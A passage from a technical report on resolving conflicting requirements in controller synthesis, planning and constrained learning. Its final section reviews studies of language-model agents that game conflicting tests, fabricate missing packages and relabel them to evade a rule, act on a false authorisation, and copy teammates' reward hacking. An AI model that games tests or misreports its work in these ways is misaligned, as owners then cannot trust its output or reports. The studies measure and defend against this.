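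Cooperative synthesis takes more computation than ordinary synthesis. On a maze of 32 by 32 cells with one moving obstacle and a door, ordinary synthesis took about 28 seconds and cooperative synthesis about 464, nearly 17 times as long. Memory use almost tripled. On a smaller example, the time rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds. A cooperative controller may also not exist, for instance if the environment can move into a position where it has no legal move. Ehlers and colleagues suggest switching between an ordinary controller and a cooperative one in such cases, and they expect few reasonable specifications to need this.

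Majumdar and colleagues impose a similar condition, non-conflictingness, which requires that the environment always remain able to meet its liveness assumptions. Their algorithm has four nested loops instead of the standard three, but its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. In the maze, the robot their algorithm produces waits for the obstacle to pass and then goes through.

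No additional LTL clause can express non-conflictingness, because a clause is true or false of a single trace, whereas non-conflictingness depends on which other futures the controller leaves possible. An engineer therefore has to rely on the synthesis algorithm to enforce it. If somebody later runs the same specification through an ordinary GR(1) tool, the resulting controller may park the robot again.

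Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize controllers that avoid exploiting a lack of well-separation, and offer faster ways to detect it.

### When the world makes the assumption false

A cooperative controller can still fail if its assumption is wrong. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that only has to work while fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, a controller that satisfies the specification may stop serving any of them. Responding more slowly or turning away one plane would obviously be better, but all three responses satisfy the implication equally well.

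Engineers usually add an assumption only when they cannot realize the specification without it, so removing it before synthesis rarely yields a controller. Bloem and colleagues review methods that recover part of the lost protection, but only against the failures each method was built to tolerate. One weakens the safety assumptions as far as the guarantees allow. Another builds a controller that still meets its guarantees after up to k violations, provided that it then has enough time without violations to recover.

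A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when people rely on an assumption like this. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the car's design in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

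Two automatic braking functions could have responded, and Uber had disabled one and delayed the other:

- **Volvo's emergency braking.** Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It gave two reasons: the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands.
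- **Uber's own braking.** When Uber's system detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. During that second, the system checked the hazard again, and the operator could take over.

Uber expected the operator to watch the road and intervene, but she had been looking at her phone, and the system gave no warning when the one-second delay began. It had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. When the delay ended, with 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

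Uber's decision resembles the repair in this section because Uber relaxed a protection that caused trouble and relied instead on an assumption about a person. However, it was an engineering decision rather than a logical synthesis problem, since nobody had proved it impossible for the car to brake for real hazards without also braking for false ones.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had reason to doubt that operators would stay attentive, since people who supervise automation for long periods tend to become complacent. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the design so that Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system was driving.

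## Making clauses soft with penalties, weights and priorities

An engineer can also keep a conflicting clause and set a penalty for breaking it. The clause is then soft, meaning the controller may break it and incur the penalty, whereas a hard clause must always hold.

### A carpet and a deadline

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel within 8 steps and never touch a carpet. It has three routes:

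| Route | Steps | Carpet cells |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 10 | 0 |
| Edge | 8 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 6 | 4 |

No route both avoids the carpet and meets the deadline. If the engineer deletes the carpet clause, a robot that minimises steps takes the shortcut and crosses four carpet cells, even though the edge route crosses only one and also meets the deadline.

If the deadline stays hard and each carpet cell adds a penalty of w, the edge route totals 8 + w and the shortcut 6 + 4w, so the robot takes the edge route once w exceeds 2/3. No value of w keeps the robot off the carpet entirely, because the detour misses the deadline. If the engineer relaxes the deadline instead, the detour totals 10, which is lower than the edge route's total once w exceeds 2.

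The penalty must also apply to the right thing. Suppose the robot incurs a single penalty W for breaking the carpet clause, however many cells it crosses. The edge route then totals 8 + W and the shortcut 6 + W, so the robot takes the shortcut however large W is. Once it has touched one cell, touching the other three adds no further penalty. This mistake is easy to make with logical clauses, because "never touch the carpet" is just as false after one cell as after four.

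### Minimum-violation planning

Several planning methods treat the goal as hard and the rules as soft. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) applies this approach to discrete models of robots. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extends it to vehicles whose dynamics limit how they can move. Its example is a car in a city with rules such as "always travel in right lane" and "do not change lanes frequently".

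The algorithm by Reyes Castro and colleagues samples a car's possible movements and builds a graph that records how long each one takes. It searches this graph together with a weighted automaton that represents the rules, to find a trajectory that reaches the goal with the least violation. As it adds samples, its answer converges to the optimum with probability one. The researchers ran it in simulation and on a self-driving urban vehicle.

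Making the goal hard is sensible when the soft rules concern lane discipline, since a driver may reasonably leave the right lane to pass an obstacle. But if the engineer also makes the rule against hitting people soft, and every route to the goal breaks it, the planner will return the least harmful of those routes, because the hard goal rules out staying at home.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) makes every LTL formula soft by giving it a reward. The planner looks for the plan whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. The algorithm needs only one synthesis procedure, whereas a brute-force planner would try every subset of the formulas.

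As with summed preference levels, many minor goals can together outweigh one important clause. If keeping off the carpet earns 100 and each delivery across it earns 5, the planner keeps the carpet clause with 19 deliveries (19 × 5 = 95) but breaks it with 21 (21 × 5 = 105). An engineer who adds two parcels to the list can therefore make the planner break a safety clause without editing that clause. Since the planner gets the 100 only if the whole carpet clause holds, it has no reason to avoid more carpet cells after entering the first.

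### Priorities or weights

A priority ordering prevents this. The planner compares plans by the highest-ranked clause first and uses lower-ranked clauses only to break ties. If the carpet clause ranks above the deliveries, the planner will not violate it to deliver more parcels, no matter how many.

The objection to priorities is that they allow no trade-offs. With the carpet ranked above the deadline, the robot takes the detour even if it is 1,000 steps long. The same problem arises with the badly parked car that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe. If the solid white line ranks above the one-metre gap, an autonomous vehicle that has to get past will leave only ten centimetres of clearance rather than touch the line. With the ranking reversed, it will move further over the line to gain the last centimetre of the gap. A sensible driver would probably cross the line a little and accept a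 slightly smaller gap.

Priorities become even stricter when outcomes depend on chance, because two plans rarely have exactly the same probability of breaking the top clause. A plan whose probability of touching the carpet is lower by one in a billion ranks higher, however late it delivers the parcel. Engineers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but then they have to choose a threshold.

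Weights let the robot trade breaches for saved steps, but a weight that works on one map can fail on another. The robot's threshold was 2/3 because the shortcut saves two steps and crosses three more cells than the edge route. If the shortcut saved six steps and still crossed three more cells, the threshold would be 2, and a robot with w = 1 would go back to crossing four cells. To choose a weight that works on every map, the engineer has to know the most steps that any breach could save.

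Priorities suit a clause that no gain on lower-ranked clauses could justify breaking, such as the ban on running the pump in methane. Weights are better for harms that people would trade against each other, such as a worn carpet and a late parcel. A specification can use both, for example by keeping a few clauses hard and weighting the rest.

### Maximum realizability

These planners choose a path in an environment that does not act against them. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) brings soft clauses to reactive synthesis, where the controller must cope with every input sequence. The hard part of the specification must be realizable. Among the controllers that satisfy it, the method looks for one that best satisfies the soft clauses.

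For a soft clause □φ, they define a ladder of weaker versions:

- □φ: φ always holds.
- ◇□φ: φ fails only finitely many times.
- □◇φ: φ holds infinitely often, though it may also fail infinitely often.
- true: the clause requires nothing.

A robot that guides visitors round a museum illustrates the ladder. The robot must keep visiting a special exhibition and should never enter the staff office, but the key to the exhibition is in the office. A robot that fetches the key once satisfies ◇□¬office, while one that enters the office on every tour satisfies only □◇¬office. The ladder correctly ranks the first robot higher.

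With several soft clauses, the method counts how many satisfy at least □◇φ, how many satisfy at least ◇□φ, and how many satisfy □φ, then compares these counts in that order. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot waiter that should serve each of two tables one step after a request but cannot be at both at once. If it meets each table's clause infinitely often, its value is (2, 0, 0). If it always serves the first table and neglects the second, its value is (1, 1, 1). Sharing the service therefore ranks higher. Comparing the counts in the opposite order would favour perfect service for one table, and Dimitrova and colleagues leave the choice of order to the application.

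### The ladder applied to the arbiter

The ladder is only slightly better than deletion for the arbiter. When G1, G2 and mutual exclusion are hard and G3 is soft, the arbiter must keep granting as long as both processes keep requesting, even if the resource is never available. In that case it breaks G3 infinitely often, so the best it can guarantee is the third rung, that the ban on granting an unavailable resource holds infinitely often.

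The alternating arbiter grants at every step, so it breaks the ban at every step while the resource stays unavailable and does not reach even that rung. Maximum realizability therefore rules it out, although deleting G3 would permit it. But an arbiter that repeats the cycle "grant g1, grant g2, grant nothing" reaches the third rung, because it obeys the ban at every third step. It achieves the best possible value even though it ignores the availability signal.

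The ladder records whether violations stop, but not whether they were avoidable or how many there were. This makes it a poor fit for some safety clauses. If an engineer made the mine pump's P2 soft, the second rung would allow the pump to run in methane a million times, as long as it eventually stopped doing so, even though one of those runs might cause an explosion.

### Finding the best controller with MaxSAT

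With n soft clauses, there are 4ⁿ combinations of rungs. For 23 clauses, the most in the published experiments, that is about 70 trillion. Dimitrova and colleagues avoid trying them one by one by translating the search into MaxSAT, the problem of setting Boolean variables so that all the hard constraints hold and the satisfied soft constraints have the greatest total weight. The method works as follows:

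1. Fix the number of states the controller may have.
2. Introduce Boolean variables for the controller's transitions and outputs.
3. Add hard constraints that make the controller satisfy the hard specification.
4. For each soft clause, add three soft constraints: weight n² for reaching □◇φ, n for ◇□φ and 1 for □φ. A controller that satisfies □φ earns all three.
5. Run the solver. If the result isn't good enough, allow more states and repeat.

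The weights reproduce the ordering exactly. For the two tables, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so sharing the service scores 2 × 4 = 8 and favouring one table scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

In the museum experiment, the robot must repeatedly lead visitors from the entrance through two exhibitions and back. It needs the office key before it can enter the second exhibition. The three soft clauses are to stay out of the office, to stay out of the library, and not to use the passage between the exhibitions when it is occupied. The only way around the passage is through the library. The weights are 9, 3 and 1, so the maximum score is 39.

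With up to six states, the solver found no controller that met the hard specification. With eight states, it took 16 minutes to find one that scored 31. With ten, it ran out of time after an hour.

The only way to make 31 from these weights is 27 + 3 + 1. All three clauses hold infinitely often, and the library clause always holds. The robot therefore satisfies only the third rung of the office clause, so it can keep going back into the office forever. One visit would be enough, since the hard specification requires the key only before the first visit to the second exhibition. Entering the office only finitely often would have raised the score to 34.

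Dimitrova and colleagues point out that better strategies exist but need more states. The robot has to remember that it already has the key, and the eight-state controller doesn't remember this. The method optimises the soft clauses only among controllers of a given size, and here the size limit led to the behaviour that the ladder was designed to rank lower.

The order of the rungs matters more in the second case study, a power network. In one instance, four generators can each supply one load, and one generator may be faulty. One load is critical and must always have power. Seven others should always have power, but when a generator is faulty, only three work and one of those must supply the critical load, so at most two of the seven can have power at once. The weights are 49, 7 and 1.

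With four states, the best controller scored 294, which is 6 × 49. It powers six of the seven loads infinitely often but does not guarantee that any of them stays on permanently, and it guarantees nothing for the seventh. Keeping two loads on permanently and the other five off would score only 2 × (49 + 7 + 1) = 114. Sharing the supply may be right for water heaters, but for computers that lose their work whenever the power fails, two reliable supplies would be better than six intermittent ones.

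This method lets the engineer see what the controller guarantees, because each score corresponds to a combination of LTL formulas. Dimitrova and colleagues criticize an earlier method that adds up average payoffs, since an average over many clauses can hide which one was poorly satisfied.

In the 2019 paper, the engineer can also rank the soft clauses by priority, but the weights do not enforce the ranking. With two clauses of three rungs each, the formula gives the higher-ranked clause weight 4 for its lowest rung and 1 for each of the other two. Each rung of the lower-ranked clause has weight 1. A controller that fully satisfies the higher-ranked clause and satisfies no rung of the other scores 6. A controller that satisfies only the lowest rung of the higher-ranked clause and all of the other scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the solver ranks the second controller higher, contrary to the engineer's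 priorities.

Giving all three rungs of the higher-ranked clause weight 4 fixes this, since the scores become 12 and 7. But the weights quadruple with each additional clause. With 23 clauses, each rung of the top-ranked clause would need a weight of about 18 trillion.

### Slack in numerical specifications

When a clause limits a speed or distance, an engineer can ask how far to move the limit. In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) repair specifications written in signal temporal logic, whose clauses require inequalities between real numbers to hold during given time intervals. They use model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again.

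When no plan satisfies the specification, Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm finds the numerical counterpart of an unrealizable core. It then adds a slack variable s ≥ 0 to constraints involved in the conflict, so that f ≤ 0 becomes f ≤ s. It usually minimises the sum of the slacks, because this tends to change only a few constraints. If necessary, it repeats the process with further constraints.

In one example, two cars approach an intersection at right angles. The controlled car must accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second squared, and the two cars must never both be inside a box one metre wide around the centre. No plan satisfies both clauses. The algorithm shrinks the box, moving one side by 0.26 metres and another by 0.07. The alternative is to lower the minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68, a slack of 0.82, so the controlled car can let the other pass first.

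The algorithm shrinks the box instead of changing the acceleration because 0.26 + 0.07 = 0.33 is less than 0.82. But 0.33 is a distance and 0.82 is an acceleration, so the comparison depends on the units. If the engineer had measured the box in centimetres, its slack would have been 33, and the algorithm would have kept the box and changed the acceleration.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cars won't collide and that the original box was too demanding. They may be right, but the repair changed the box, which was the specification's only definition of a collision. They let the designer relax the acceleration limit instead, and support weights that protect particular clauses.

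A second example shows how much the weights can change a repair. The controlled car starts from rest and can accelerate by at most 1. If the other car starts at a speed of at least 0.5, the controlled car must always travel at 0.5 or more. The other car starts at 0.55, so the controlled car has already broken its guarantee at time zero. Ghosh and colleagues obtain three repairs:

- **A high price on changing the guarantee.** The algorithm raises the threshold in the assumption from 0.5 to 0.56. The other car's speed of 0.55 is now too low, so the controlled car has no speed to maintain.
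- **A high price on changing the assumption.** The algorithm lowers the required speed from 0.5 to −0.01, which lets the controlled car stand still.
- **A change to the time interval.** The car must travel at 0.5 or more from 0.6 seconds onwards.

In the first repair, a high penalty was meant to protect the guarantee, but changing the assumption carried a lower penalty, so the algorithm did that instead and made the guarantee irrelevant. The second repair is also far too permissive, because the car needs slack only at the first three steps, while it gathers speed, but the algorithm applies the largest of those slacks to the whole run. Changing the interval is the best repair, because it relaxes the requirement only while the car cannot reach the required speed.

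In a lane-changing example, the algorithm keeps the clause against collisions and raises the car's limits on acceleration from 1 to 3.5 and on speed from 1 to 1.54. This gives safety the right priority in the specification, but if the old acceleration limit described what the engine could do, the car could not carry out the repaired plan.

### When a penalty preserves the original solution

A controller might break a softened clause to improve its objective slightly, even when it could satisfy every clause. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) addresses this with exact penalties. If the weight on violations is large enough, the softened problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one.

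Whether a controller still obeys a softened clause can depend on the penalty's form and weight. Suppose a controller minimises (v − 30)², where v is a car's speed, and the speed limit is 25. If the limit is a hard constraint, the best speed is 25. Suppose the limit is instead softened by adding a linear penalty, w · (v − 25), for speeds above 25. At a speed of 25, driving slightly faster reduces the original objective at a rate of 10 per unit of speed. The best speed is therefore still 25 if w is 10 or more. If w is 4, the best speed is 28.

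With a quadratic penalty, w · (v − 25)², the best speed is 25 + 5/(1 + w), which is above 25 for every w. Even a weight of 99 leaves the car driving at 25.05. The penalty for a tiny breach is almost zero, so a tiny breach is always worthwhile.

The threshold of 10 is the Lagrange multiplier of the speed limit, which measures how quickly the cost would fall if the limit rose. The multiplier depends on the situation, so an engineer needs a weight high enough for every situation the controller might face. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a linear term that is too small can lose the exact-penalty property, but a large one can also be detrimental.

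Exactness guarantees nothing when the original problem has no solution. Suppose a door in the robot's building sometimes opens, creating a route with 8 steps and no carpet. With w = 0.6 and the deadline hard, the robot uses the door when it is open, because the door route costs 8 and the shortcut costs 6 + 4 × 0.6 = 8.4. The softened clause then behaves like the hard one. When the door is closed, the edge route costs 8.6, so the robot takes the shortcut and crosses four carpet cells. The penalty is exact for w above 1/2, but w must be above 2/3 to limit the damage when a breach is unavoidable. Testing the robot only with the door open would not reveal this difference.

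### Slack on the goal only

A common design in robotics puts slack on the goal and none on safety. It uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive exactly when the system is safe, and a function V that measures how far the system is from its goal. At each moment, the controller chooses an action u and a slack δ that minimise

u² + p·δ²

subject to two constraints on how quickly h and V change:

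- Safety: dh/dt ≥ −α·h
- Progress: dV/dt ≤ −c·V + δ

Here α, c and p are positive constants. The safety constraint lets h fall, but more and more slowly as h approaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe. The progress constraint pushes the system towards the goal, and δ allows it to fall short, with a penalty weighted by p. Since δ does not appear in the safety constraint, no value of p allows the system to violate safety.

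Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a goal at position 6 and must not pass position 5. If x is its position and u its speed, the barrier function h = 5 − x gives the safety constraint u ≤ α·(5 − x). The robot therefore slows down as it approaches 5 and never passes it. The slack lets it make less progress than the goal constraint requires, so it waits one unit short of its goal.

This design reverses the priorities of minimum-violation planning, where the vehicle always arrives and breaks whatever rules it must to get there. Here the robot may wait forever, which is also a failure but usually a less serious one. The engineer must also say which clause is the goal, and the design works only if the safety constraints can always be satisfied together. A robot with two barriers that require opposite movements has no permitted action, just as the mine pump has none when P1 and P2 are both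 hard.

In the mine, the engineer can keep P2 hard and penalize every step on which the water is high and the pump is off. If the penalty is large enough, the controller runs the pump in high water whenever there is no methane. The methane exception to P1 requires the same behaviour, but here nobody has to write the exception. The penalty has to apply at each step, because with a single penalty for breaking P1, the controller could leave the pump off forever after the first unavoidable breach.

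### Limits that adjust during learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected amount of violation below a limit. Lagrangian methods learn how heavily to penalise each violation, raising the penalty while the agent is above the limit and lowering it while the agent is below it. The constrained learners that almost never satisfied P1 in the mine used methods of this kind.

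If the limits conflict, the penalty weights never settle. Suppose the delivery robot must average at most 8 steps and zero carpet cells. Each time it takes the edge route, it exceeds the carpet limit by one, and the weight on carpet rises until the detour has the lower penalty. The robot then takes the detour and exceeds the step limit by two, and the weight on steps rises until the edge route has the lower penalty again. If both weights adjust at the same rate, the robot ends up taking the detour on about one run in five, while both weights grow without bound. Nobody chose that proportion, which follows from the rates at which the weights adjust.

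Resilient constrained learning relaxes the limits as part of training. The engineer specifies a penalty h(u) for raising a limit by u, and each further unit adds a larger penalty than the last. The algorithm raises the limit until the penalty for raising it slightly further equals the reward gained by doing so.

Suppose the robot's deadline stays fixed at an average of 8 steps, and the algorithm may relax only the carpet limit. It must allow an average of at least one cell, because no mixture of routes that meets the deadline averages fewer. Each extra cell allowed shortens the average run by 2/3 of a step, because the robot can replace some edge routes with shortcuts. If the penalty is h(u) = u², it rises at a rate of 2 steps per cell at a limit of 1. This exceeds the 2/3-step reduction, so the algorithm stops there and the robot always takes the edge route. With the smaller penalty h(u)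 = u²/4, the rate at 1 is only 1/2, so the algorithm raises the limit to 4/3, where the rate reaches 2/3. The robot then takes the shortcut on one run in nine.

The rising penalty ensures that further breaches are still penalized, and the engineer can see from the final limits which requirement was relaxed and by how much. But the limits apply only to averages. A robot that averages 4/3 carpet cells still crosses four on some runs, so such limits are unsuitable for a clause that a single violation can make worthless.

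The method also tends to relax the requirement that blocks the most reward. Like a search for the smallest repair, it would therefore tend to relax one availability limit rather than the response limits of ten processes, unless the engineer sets a much steeper penalty for relaxing the availability limit.

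## When a language-model agent decides which requirement to drop

Resilient constrained learning at least leaves a set of final limits, which show the engineer what the algorithm relaxed. A language-model agent, which is a language model that runs commands and edits files to complete a task, usually gets its requirements in ordinary prose, and no synthesis tool checks them for conflicts first. If two requirements conflict, the agent resolves the conflict while it works, and people may have to read what it did to find out which one it dropped.

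### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built programming tasks with a deliberate conflict. They started from two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. Each task has a description of what the code should do and a set of tests that run the code and compare its results with expected values. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

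- **One-off:** one expected value changes. If the description implies that f(2) is 4, the test now demands 5.
- **Conflicting:** the original test stays and a second one contradicts it, so the tests demand both 4 and 5.

Zhong and colleagues discarded every altered SWE-bench task whose tests still passed with the original fix or with no fix, which left 349 tasks of each kind. They did not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks of each kind because those had no standard solutions.

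Three requirements conflict in these tasks: the code must do what the description states, the code must pass the tests, and the agent must leave the tests unchanged. Together they form an unrealizable core, but the agent can satisfy any two by dropping the third. It can follow the description, leave the tests unchanged and fail one; tailor the code to the altered tests and contradict the description; or follow the description and edit the tests so that the code passes.

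The number of requirements dropped doesn't determine which one the agent should drop, but the instructions do. They put the description first and forbid changes to the tests, so the agent should drop the requirement to pass the tests. Whenever it passes, it has dropped a different requirement instead, and Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, o3 passed 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. The newer Claude models passed less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

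Different models dropped different requirements. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks they passed. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but at least 42% of their passes came from code that satisfied the tests in ways the description did not allow, such as recognising a particular test and returning the answer needed to pass it.

Models may pass some of these tests because they misread the task. One SWE-bench task asked for a database tool to stop using two outdated option names, and the altered test required the outdated option to take precedence when both the old and new ones were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The one-off tasks are easier to misread because their tests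 agree with each other and can look like a more exact statement of what the user wants. That may partly explain why GPT-5 passed more of them, though one wrong value is also easier to satisfy than two contradictory ones.

A second model that reviewed the transcripts often accepted such explanations. Reviewing models caught 86–89% of the passes on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

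The rates apply to tasks that the researchers made impossible, so they don't show how often agents break requirements in ordinary work. But when Zhong and colleagues ran the same reviewing models on the unaltered benchmarks and read some of the flagged transcripts, most of those they read contained real violations.

### What the instructions change

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. In the loosest, they told the agent to follow the description, pass all the tests and not modify them. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor the code to pass. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%.

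A third prompt left out the instruction to pass all the tests. In principle, this removes the conflict, because an agent can follow the description, leave the tests alone and submit code that fails one of them without disobeying any instruction. Both models still passed more than 85% of the tasks. They had no tools for editing files in this setting, so they must have written code that contradicted the description.

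Deleting the requirement from the prompt therefore did not stop the agents from pursuing it. One reason may be that the software around the agents reported failed tests after each submission and let them try again. But on SWE-bench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate only from 33% to 38%, so feedback probably does not fully explain the behavior. Models may also have learned in training to treat passing tests as the goal.

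The prompt made less difference on SWE-bench, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Letting agents end the task had a larger effect on some models. The strict prompt already told agents to stop at a flawed test, but the set-up kept them working for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a human and exit, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Part of GPT-5's original rate therefore came from a set-up in which stopping, as the prompt asked, did not end the task. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

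Restricting access to the tests also helps. Hiding the tests cut the rate almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and prevented edits, which were Claude Opus 4.1's main method, but it did not stop agents from tailoring their code to the tests.

### Recognising that a task is impossible

An agent can report a conflict only if it recognises one. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so, without tempting them to break a rule. They had three models solve tasks by calling software tools, such as a payment service. If every successful run on a task used the same tool, the researchers removed it. This produced 1,036 tasks. Agents had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and reply with a stop signal if it was not.

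All nine models often continued when they should not have. Averaged across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 did this least, on 23.5% of tasks, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model did it most, on 73.9%. On the benchmark with the longest interactions, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued on 99.1% of tasks.

These rates may be slightly too high. Another route may exist even when three models all used the same tool, and when people checked 283 of the tasks, they confirmed just over 94% as infeasible. On the rest, continuing may have been right. The measure also does not penalize refusing a feasible task, so a model that refused every task would score perfectly.

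Skill at solvable tasks did not guarantee good judgement about impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the largest share of the original tasks, 59.6%, but wrongly continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent considerably reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing, to 17.5%.

### Inventing a missing dependency

Setting up a software project for the first time often fails because a required package is unavailable. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects whose tests needed a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private company server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement or changed the tests.

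When no rule forbade replacement packages, the agent in SetupX, a set-up system, wrote a fake package in all 16 runs with the model Qwen3.5-Plus. This is a loophole in the sense used throughout this report, because the fake package met the requirement that the tests pass and broke no instruction, but the project's owner would hardly want it.

Matter then added an explicit rule to close the loophole. The rule forbade the agent to write a substitute for an unavailable package and required it to report that it could not configure the environment. Fabrication fell to 15 of 24 runs. In some of these, the agent quoted the rule and then described the forbidden action as something else, in one case calling its fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

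Matter built a simpler agent to test the possible remedies separately, and ran it 16 times per condition with each of two models. The table shows how many runs ended with a fabricated package or altered tests.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against gaming the tests | 16 | 16 |
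| The general policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that names fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| A policy that names fake packages, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction and the tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool had no effect on its own because neither model used it. A general policy also failed on its own, and when Matter combined it with the tool, it helped only one model. The policy worked much better when it named the forbidden behaviour.

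Under the direct instruction, Qwen fabricated nothing in 13 of its 16 runs, but in those runs it kept trying until it reached the limit of 60 steps. When the setup was changed so that a report ended the run, 15 of 16 runs ended with a report. Fabrications fell from 3 to none, which could be chance with so few runs, but the change in how the runs ended is clear.

As on LiveCodeBench, removing the goal from the wording did not help. In an earlier comparison, Matter asked one group of agents to make the tests pass and another only to report whether they passed. Both groups fabricated the package in all 24 runs on the impossible projects.

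The best remedy also failed to work by itself in another system, Repo2Run. When Matter added it to Repo2Run's prompt, all 16 runs still fabricated, and changing how the agent called its tools reduced this only to 13. Fabrication stopped when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated after every step, to pass the tests. An engineer who adds a prohibition to a prompt may therefore need to remove every other instruction that pushes the agent towards the forbidden action.

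### Claimed authority

A user sometimes has the right to lift a restriction, so an agent may have to judge whether a permission is real. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested this with seven conflicting tasks from *ImpossibleBench* and three newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The system prompt, which outranks later messages, forbade changes to the tests. In one condition, a later message claimed that a human had authorised changes. In a second, a message reported that another agent had changed the tests without consequences. In a third, the message reported that another agent's change had been reversed as a violation. The fourth condition gave none of this information.

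The agents edited the tests in only 3 of 202 valid episodes, and all three included the false authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two episodes and Gemini in one, where it reversed the edit on its next turn. No agent edited the tests in the 104 episodes with a report about another agent.

Newer models may still break requirements despite these low figures. Every message stated that the tests contained a contradiction and that changing them was out of scope, so the agent did not have to discover either fact. Zhang also counted only edits to the tests, so an agent that tailored its code to the tests, as GPT-5 and o3 often did, would not appear in the count.

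The available tools may affect whether the agent takes a claimed permission seriously. With the false authorisation and a tool that required a formal patch for each edit, Sol considered changing the tests in one of seven episodes and never changed them. With the same authorisation and a full set of editing tools, Sol considered changing them in five of seven episodes and did so in two. The numbers are too small to rule out chance.

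The prompt's wording more clearly affected what the agents did after leaving the tests alone. Under a strict prompt that did not tell it how to finish, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated the problem to a human in all 53 episodes. Under wording from *ImpossibleBench* that told agents to stop at a flawed test, it escalated in only 6 of 28, although it could still have done so in the rest. Sol escalated in only 10 of 67 episodes across all prompts. An agent that stops without reporting the problem respects the restriction, but the owner may not learn that the tests are wrong.

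### How a dropped requirement spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test.

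Of the agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% broke the rule when working alone, and 33% did so in the first round of teamwork, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference was explained by a sentence, present only in the teams' instructions, stating that the system accepts any code that passes the tests the agents can see. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 broke the rule, while only 4 of 68 team agents did without it.

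The sentence only described how the software accepted work. It didn't permit breaking the rule, but the agents acted as if passing had become more important than following it.

When the team record showed that a teammate's violation had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also broke the rule, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the violation only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 violations, but 59 of 172 agents still broke the rule after seeing a violation in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected.

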